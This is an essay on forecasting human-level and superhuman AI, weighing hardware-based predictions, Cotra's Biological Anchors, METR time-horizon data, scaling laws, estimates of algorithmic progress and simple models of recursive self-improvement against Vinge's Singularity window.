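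Artificial intelligence did not reach the human level on any of these dates. The robots Moravec described in 2004 navigated with onboard computers that performed about 10⁹ operations per second, which he equated with a guppy's brain. In 2020, when Fugaku had passed every figure up to the top of Carlsmith's synapse estimate, the most advanced AI was GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text but could not reliably complete long tasks.

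This delay refutes the idea that human-level AI appears as soon as some computer matches the brain, but it counts less against the best-known forecasters because none of them predicted that. Moravec thought in 1998 that supercomputers would be powerful enough within a decade, but that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when people were plentiful and cheap. He expected machines with humanlike abilities once suitable hardware cost about $1,000, which he put in the 2020s. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he dated brain-level $1,000 computers to around 2020 and mastery of most of the software to 2029. Vinge had also expected the software to lag behind the hardware.

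Their hardware predictions have done fairly well. In the 1980s Moravec predicted 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030, and the V100 offered up to ten times that in 2020. But AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), in its 2020 revision, gave only a 30% chance that machines could already match the brain's computing power at the brain's running cost, and a further 45% chance that they would by 2040.

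The delay also doesn't measure how long the software takes, because nobody knows whether or when computers became as powerful as the brain. If 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough to match the brain, researchers have had a powerful enough machine since 2008, and the software has taken at least 18 years so far. If the brain needs 10²¹, no computer has matched it yet. A defender of hardware forecasts can therefore explain any failed forecast by raising the estimate for the brain, which makes the method hard to test.

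Matching the brain also takes memory and fast communication between parts, not just operations per second. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimates that the brain can pass between one and thirty times as many messages per second among its parts as the best supercomputer of the time. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the connections between chips, not processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

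Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. These simulations use simplified neurons and do not think, because nobody has the data to set their parameters or knows which biological details matter. Scientists quoted by the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expect a true emulation to take a few more decades. Brain emulation has therefore not produced a mind despite plenty of computing power, because researchers lack the necessary knowledge of the particular brain they would emulate.

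### Cotra's forecast from training compute

A computer that can run a brain-like program may still be far too slow to produce one. Machine learning produces a program by training it, which involves running it an enormous number of times. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

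This suggests a different forecast. Training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so an estimate of the training compute for human-level AI already includes part of the difficulty of the software. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, used this idea in a 2020 report known as Biological Anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and the same blog's later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explain her method, which in outline is this:

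1. Estimate how much computing power the brain uses while it works.
2. Estimate how much training compute a neural network of similar power would need with present methods.
3. Repeat the estimate with other biological quantities as the starting point, such as all the computation that animal brains have performed during evolution, and take a weighted average.
4. Project how fast spending on training grows, how fast computing gets cheaper, and how fast better algorithms reduce the amount needed.
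5. Find the year in which the available compute meets the requirement.

Step 2 depends heavily on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a research project might have to work for weeks first, using far more computation for each round of feedback. Cotra therefore calculated separate requirements for tasks of different lengths.

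Cotra's result centred on the 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own forecast to about 2040, and Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which let AI speed up AI research, gave 2043. Most forecasters now think both models' dates look too late, and the retrospective attributes the error mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied largely on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than the study found, because researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow benchmark than for general ability. She admitted that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

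John Crox compared the forecasts with data for 2020 to 2025 from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold, because physical compute rose 3.6 times a year and algorithms became three times as efficient. According to the review, the models had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year, that takes

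12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years,

which leads from 2020 to 2042. At 10.7-fold it takes under 12 years and leads to 2032. This division ignores much of the models' detail, but it comes close to Davidson's original date and to the 2030 that Crox obtained by rerunning his model with the new data.

#### Cotra's critics

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He did not believe that biological quantities are evidence of how much compute an artificial mind needs, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant before the predicted date. The retrospective concedes that his shorter timelines now look better, but no such approach has yet replaced deep learning. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model was mostly a restatement of an assumption that hardware would keep improving, and he distrusted how much it depended on a lightly researched figure for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn,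 an AI safety researcher, thought that using single fixed values for such inputs made the model overconfident. He was right, since Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median.

Some of the argument at the time was about the growth of spending on compute, which she got nearly right. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compares her assumptions with those of tournament forecasters and finds that disagreement about this input changed the result more than disagreement about any other input it could compare.

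*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, objects that the hard part was estimating the compute needed for human-level AI, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. That judgement is premature, because nobody has built such an AI. The retrospective's defence has the same weakness. It credits the model because the corrected version gives 2030, which matches current opinion, but that opinion could be mistaken. The record so far supports Cotra's expectation that more effective compute would keep producing better AI, but her estimate of how much is enough can't be tested until human-level AI arrives.

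### Vinge's window in late 2026

Greater-than-human intelligence did not appear before 2005, and four years of Vinge's window remain.

It is less clear what would count as the event. Superhuman skill at one task cannot be enough, or Deep Blue would have brought the Singularity in 1997. Vinge's route through human-computer interfaces seems to set a low bar, since it requires only that users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", and somebody could claim this for a scientist who works with a current language model. But in 1993 Vinge made a similar claim for a PhD with a workstation and still placed the event at least twelve years away. On a fair reading, his definition requires an intelligence that surpasses the best people across most intellectual work, and progress that speeds up mainly because of that intelligence.

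#### METR's time horizons

Much of the case that this is near rests on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original series. If that rate held, time horizons would grow from an eight-hour day to a working year of 2,000 hours in eight doublings, or two years and eight months. Before Vinge's window closes, successors to a model of late 2026 could therefore complete tasks that take people a working year.

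Statisticians and bloggers have checked whether the measurements are reliable enough for forecasting. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them thirty. Progress from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than progress from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, that error shifts a forecast by only about five months. The greater risk to forecasts is that the tasks do not represent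 real work.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 supports both sides. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast gains in abilities relevant to AI research, and say these abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said such failures on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a program checks the answer, but this is much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to show.

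#### Inside the AI companies

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks mislead for this reason. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend would suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than in the forecasts he criticises. This is better evidence about useful work than a benchmark is, but it covers only a few months, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

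The evidence about Anthropic suggests the opposite. On 5 November METR published a study based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away.

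The study is serious evidence that AI already speeds up AI development, but it does not describe Vinge's event, because Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. The measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

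#### How far the forecasts differ

Forecasts still fall on both sides of the window's end. Astral Codex Ten describes current forecasts for human-level AI as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is much more sceptical, but it predates most of the progress that METR has measured. Vinge's event requires more than human-level ability, so even someone who expects human-level AI in 2029 has to add the time it takes to get from there to superhuman AI.

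The forecasters disagree mostly about whether models that succeed at checkable tasks will also succeed at choosing a research direction or noticing that a question is badly posed. Another doubling of the time horizon on programming tasks would do little to settle the disagreement. If METR's staff began to find tests designed by the models useful, that would be much stronger evidence that the event was close.

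## Whether more hardware leads to better software

Cotra's forecast assumed that enough training compute would produce the software for human-level AI. If this is even partly right, it answers the software objection better than any argument about brains or chess, because people could use hardware to make the software. Vinge's premise that the software would be ready in time would then depend much less on luck.

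### How training turns computing power into a program

A language model has two parts: a fairly short program that people write, and billions of numbers, the parameters, that nobody writes. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them by repeating these steps:

1. Give the network a passage of text and calculate the probability it assigns to each possible next token.
2. Compare this with the token that really came next, and calculate the error, called the *loss*.
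3. Work out for every parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss.
4. Change each parameter a little in the better direction.

If the network has N parameters, predicting one token takes about 2N operations, and working out the changes takes about twice as many again. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, the estimate used by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

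Suppose a company buys a computer ten times as fast as its old one. If it trains the same network on the same text, it gets the same model in a tenth of the time. This is what the critics mean by processing speed, and it does not make the model more intelligent. But the company can also train for as long as before, with about three times as many parameters and three times as much text. This produces a different program, which may do things the first could not do at any speed.

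Training is a kind of rewiring, like the one Vinge imagined for the dog, and more compute allows both more training and a larger network. The dog that only thinks faster is therefore a good comparison for a finished model on a faster chip, but not for a model trained with more compute. Training can still produce only what the network's design allows, and it improves only what the loss measures.

### What a larger budget buys

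The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the network design behind most current language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss fell as a power of the training compute:

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

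Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. These gains are small for the compute used, but the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

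Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers who followed this advice were using their computing budgets inefficiently. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in computing mostly to enlarge the model, with 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as much text. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's small models and partly to a fixed training schedule that made results from runs on less text look worse than necessary.

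"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes a model called Chinchilla, which was trained with the same amount of computation as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and learned from more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher and three other larger models on a large range of tasks. Chinchilla and Gopher differed clearly in ability, despite equal training computation, because researchers had found a better way to use it.

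Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, but made a mistake in the fitting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a published graph and got

L = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085 ÷ D^0.366

The first term is the loss that no model could avoid, since nobody can predict every next word. The second is the penalty for too small a network, and the third is the penalty for too little text. The formula gives the following values for Gopher, Chinchilla and a model like Chinchilla with ten times the compute.

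| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Ten times as much compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss (the sum of the two penalties) but lowers the total loss by less than 3%. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is only half as large, yet Chinchilla improved on Gopher by more than 7% in a wide-ranging exam. Small changes in loss can accompany noticeable changes in ability, though the formula does not predict which abilities will change.

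The formula also shows that compute helps only if developers divide it sensibly between enlarging the network and training it longer. A network with a billion parameters, for example, could never get below a loss of about 2.17, however long it trained.

Later work has mostly confirmed Chinchilla's rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this made no meaningful difference to the rule. The rule minimises only the cost of training. Companies that expect to run a model billions of times train smaller networks on far more text, because smaller networks are cheaper to run.

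*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model, because different experiments give different slopes. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually fit these laws with the network design and training text held fixed. The laws are therefore good evidence that more compute improves the results of a given method, but they cannot show whether that method leads to superhuman intelligence or when somebody will find a better one.

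### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay, is the most influential defence of computing power in AI. Sutton argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten, by a large margin, methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. He explained that available computing power hardly changes during the few years a research project usually lasts, so building in human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that can't.

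He gave four main examples:

- In chess, most researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but deep search beat Kasparov.
- In Go, about twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play made earlier attempts to encode human knowledge irrelevant.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
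- In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes for neural networks that learn what to look for.

If Sutton is right, the critics have misunderstood what software AI needs. He thought the contents of a mind were hopelessly complex, so AI would need methods that discover them rather than a programmer to write them all down. Such methods improve with more hardware. Vinge's hope in 2005 for evolved programs and neural nets rested on the same idea.

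Sutton's evidence in "The Bitter Lesson" is a set of historical cases that he chose, without measurements. His account also leaves room for the critics' objection, since he wrote that in these fields massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". People found those means, sometimes decades after they first had the idea, and nobody could have predicted the timing from hardware trends. The vision networks he cited still contain built-in human ideas, including convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image. He regarded these as minimal. But if any human idea that works well with more compute counts as a general method, the lesson becomes hard to refute.

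#### Dependence on data

Learning also requires data. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula predicts that an infinitely large network trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount Chinchilla used, would have a loss of 1.892. Without more training text, unlimited hardware would therefore remove only about half of Chinchilla's avoidable loss.

The quality of the training text matters as well as the amount. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) combined a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year, and trained small models on the combinations. At the largest compute budget, better text reduced the compute needed for the same test results by a factor of 12, while better recipes alone reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

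That is a strong result for small models answering fairly easy questions, but it may not hold for large ones. A small network has limited capacity and gains a lot from carefully selected text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The experimenters also warned against concluding that work on the recipes mattered less. Much of that work kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that would not appear in small runs.

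A game-playing program can avoid the data shortage by generating its own data as it plays against itself. Companies also use models to write or improve training text, so hardware can produce data there too. The experiment did not test how far this can go.

#### Ideas that suit the hardware

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the chips and programming tools of its time, not because it is better than its rivals.

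The transformer may be an example of a method that succeeded partly because it suited the available hardware. An older design, the LSTM, processes a text one token after another, so each step depends on the one before. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which has been a great advantage since clock speeds stalled and chip makers turned to parallel hardware. If serial processors had become very fast instead, researchers might have drawn the bitter lesson from some other method.

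Hooker's argument casts doubt on the idea that the winning methods are the best possible ones. It also means that hardware influences which software people develop, so the two trends are less independent than the critics assume. But it does not support the hope that any kind of hardware progress will lead to better software. Operations per second can keep rising while chips become worse suited to the next idea that AI needs.

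### Old and new solvers on old and new computers

Researchers have tried to separate hardware's contribution to AI's progress from that of better algorithms. The cleanest attempt outside games tested SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. They gave each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

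| Computer | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 37 to 73 solved, average 53 | 77 to 106 solved, average 94 |
| 2019 | 71 to 93 solved, average 80 | 188 to 195 solved, average 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. One of the old solvers, Grasp, gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware improvements, solving 76 problems instead of 73.

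In the table, however, the split of credit between hardware and software depends on which improves first. Both improvements together added 138 problems to the average. If the hardware improves first, it adds 27 of them (20%), and the software gets credit for the other 80%. If the software improves first, it adds 41 (30%), and the hardware gets credit for the other 70%. About half of the total gain appears only when new solvers run on the new computer, and no calculation can determine which of the two should get credit for that half.

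The figures would also change with other problems or another time limit. The new solvers on the new computer solved nearly all 200 problems, so a harder set might have shown a larger combined gain from hardware and software.

### Estimates for language models

For language models, researchers usually measure *algorithmic progress* by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

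Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Because AI tests soon become too easy, they built a statistical model that places many tests, and the systems that took them, on one scale of ability, so that they could compare systems that had never taken the same test. Their estimates were higher. Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, collects the results in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gives a wider interval for the first study, based on updated data.

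| Estimate | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models only | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 |

The ranges differ in kind, and the narrow one in the last row covers only the random error of one experiment. The error bars on the estimates that Epoch AI graphs run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He said his guess could change from one day to the next.

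The estimates vary partly because data is scarce. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so some estimates rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the saving over a year would be 5¹², or 244 million-fold, which is absurd. The statistical models reduce the effect of such outliers, but the first study did so by assuming that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who studies AI progress, argued that correcting this assumption might make the estimated yearly rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

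The measure also counts too many things as algorithms. In practice it is whatever improvement the growth of compute does not explain, and that includes improvement from better training text. It can even include improvement that depends on extra compute, as in *distillation*, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This appears to be a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

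Similar estimates don't necessarily confirm one another, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of progress that all come to about three- or fourfold a year, but two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running it.

### Gains that depend on scale

A tenfold efficiency gain every year would make training a million times more efficient in six years. Ho found this hard to believe when he compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, because their designs don't differ nearly that much.

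An earlier study had estimated that algorithmic improvements reduced the compute models needed 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find those improvements. They replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold reduction in small models.

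They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and found that the advantage of the transformer grew with scale. To reach a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the trend implies these savings:

352 (from LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's division of the budget) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

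This accounts for most of the 22,000-fold estimate on a logarithmic scale. But the extrapolation is very long, from under 10¹⁷ operations in the largest LSTM runs to around 10²² in the budgets of 2023, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues also did not experiment with training text, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, progress can't be cleanly divided between hardware and algorithms. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and its advantage would have kept growing because companies kept buying more compute. The standard method of measuring algorithmic progress would record the growth from this one invention as a steady stream of new algorithms.

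The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered transformers with a *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year as budgets rise when they are compared with LSTMs, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is

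capability = A × T

and an extreme version of what Gundlach and colleagues found is

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Under the second formula, a laboratory with a small computer (T = 10) gets a capability of 100 whether A is 10 or 1,000. With a large computer (T = 1,000), the better algorithm raises capability a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million.

Researchers may not be able to recognise a good algorithm until they can afford to try it at scale. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. This need for large trials would help Vinge's argument, because it gives a reason for software to improve along with hardware. It also fits his guess that writing the software would take many false starts and machines much more powerful than the brain.

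The same finding makes his forecast more fragile. If the benefits of new algorithms appear only as computing budgets grow, a halt in hardware progress would slow software too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers the more hopeful explanation that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. With fixed hardware, they might look for and find other kinds of improvement. Nobody has tested this, since budgets have grown throughout the period the data cover.

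### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Training compute and ability do not always rise together, judging by OpenAI's models of 2025. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including programming. The compute figures are estimates from outside OpenAI.

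Epoch AI attributes the change to *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it further to do particular things well. Most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for the first stage, *pre-training*, as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

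This supports the critics, because a better method beat a larger budget, as it had with Chinchilla and Gopher, and nobody could have predicted from hardware trends when the new method would arrive. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, also quotes the Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

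*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much a model should improve with ten times as much pre-training compute. Meta released the eight models within eight months, and they range from 1 to 405 billion parameters. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 as much as expected, or slightly more. Scaling therefore still worked, but the new methods produced a larger gain for less money.

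GPT-5 is not evidence that OpenAI could do with less hardware. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on all research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once its experiments are included. Reasoning models also tend to use more test-time compute. The saving in training compute was partly a one-off, because tripling post-training adds only 2% to the total when post-training is 1% of it, but doubles the total when post-training is half. For this reason, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next main model to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

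### Skill and the ability to learn

A sceptic can accept all these gains but deny that they are gains in intelligence. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill, or how well a system does a task, from intelligence, or how efficiently it acquires new skills from limited experience. By this definition, a model that has practised on every kind of exam question may be very skilled but not very intelligent. *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) discusses a similar definition, based on how much data a system needs to become competent in a new field. Patel doubts that models have improved much by this measure in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data.

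In scaling experiments, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same loss with less text, so extra hardware does make learning somewhat more efficient. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of how much. A network with 70 billion parameters needs about 620 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.0, one with 280 billion parameters needs about 300 billion, and an infinitely large one would still need about 120 billion. Enlarging the 70-billion-parameter network can therefore never reduce the requirement by more than a factor of about five. The exact figures are uncertain, but any formula of this form has such a minimum, and getting below it requires a different method or better text.

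This limit applies to learning from scratch. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions because its training covered so much relevant material. People also learn quickly partly because of what they already know, as when a chemist learns a new reaction faster than a novice does. Whether this counts as intelligence or stored skill depends on how much credit we give for earlier experience, which Chollet discounts in his definition of intelligence.

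Chollet designed a set of puzzles, known as ARC, to measure the difference. Each puzzle in the original set shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unfamiliar rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Because the rules are new, memorised answers should not help. A high score is good evidence that a machine can do more than repeat what it has seen. It is weaker evidence about efficiency if developers trained the machine on thousands of similar puzzles, since practice could then replace the ability the puzzles are meant to measure.

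The *harness*, the software around a model during a test, complicates the result further. It determines what the model sees, what it can store for later and how often it can try. A better harness can raise the score without changing the model's parameters. Anybody who uses the model with that harness benefits from the gain, but part of the credit belongs to the people who designed the harness, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same harness for both.

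Other researchers doubt that more compute will be enough, regardless of test results. Yann LeCun, whom Walsh quoted on the importance of large networks, has long argued that models trained to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He expected another age of research from 2026. Both men helped to show what larger networks could do, and they still think hardware matters, but they believe the present method needs another idea. Their view is a narrower form of the software objection. Scaling laws cannot settle whether they are right, because these laws describe how much a method improves with compute, not which abilities it cannot produce.

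## Whether faster machine researchers would start a runaway

Suppose someone finds whatever idea is still missing, and companies can run machines that do AI research as well as people and much faster. In step 4 of Vinge's argument, such machines create better successors at ever shorter intervals. In the speed explosion, the intervals shorten because every doubling of speed is assumed to take the researchers the same amount of thought. Sceptics about the runaway reject that assumption because they expect each improvement to take more thought than the last, or to depend on things that faster thinking can't speed up, such as experiments.

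### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In Chalmers's version of Good's argument, each machine designs a more intelligent successor, until one is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Most of Chalmers's argument follows from definitions and logic. Its substantive claim, which he called the *proportionality thesis*, is that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can build must also be 10% better than the best its designer could build. Chalmers thought this thesis was perhaps the most promising part of the argument for opponents to challenge. Intelligence might have an upper limit, the gains might shrink with each generation, or intelligence might have little to do with skill at designing machines.

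The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and only for enough generations to get from the human level to superintelligence.

Chalmers argued that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. As an example, he wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He added that the example concerns design ability, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such machines. Both objections are good. A runaway requires returns to stay high, and the example shows at most that they were high once.

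### A simple model of research that speeds itself up

Economists who study this problem replace "intelligence" with quantities they may be able to measure. One is the efficiency of AI software, A, which doubles when the same result takes half the computing power. Suppose machines do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers, or run the same number twice as fast, so research goes twice as fast. But the easier improvements have already been made, so the next doubling may take more work.

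Let r be the number of times A doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles:

A ∝ (total research)^r

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Because the research also goes twice as fast, the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

Progress accelerates only if r is greater than one, meaning that each doubling of research input more than doubles the software's efficiency.

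In an accelerating case where r = 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second needs 1.41 times as much research. The machines do that research at twice the speed, so it takes 0.71 of a year. The third doubling takes half a year. The intervals keep shrinking, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years.

If r = ½, the second doubling needs four times as much research at twice the speed, so it takes two years. The third takes four years and the fourth takes eight. Progress slows even though the machines still do all the research and improve themselves.

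| Returns (r) | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.1 | 4.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| ½ | 31 years | 1,023 years |

When r = 1.1, growth accelerates, but too slowly to match Vinge's runaway. It reaches infinity only after about 16 years, and for the first few years it would look much like steady growth. Passing the threshold is therefore not enough to produce a takeoff in under a hundred hours, which Vinge thought plausible.

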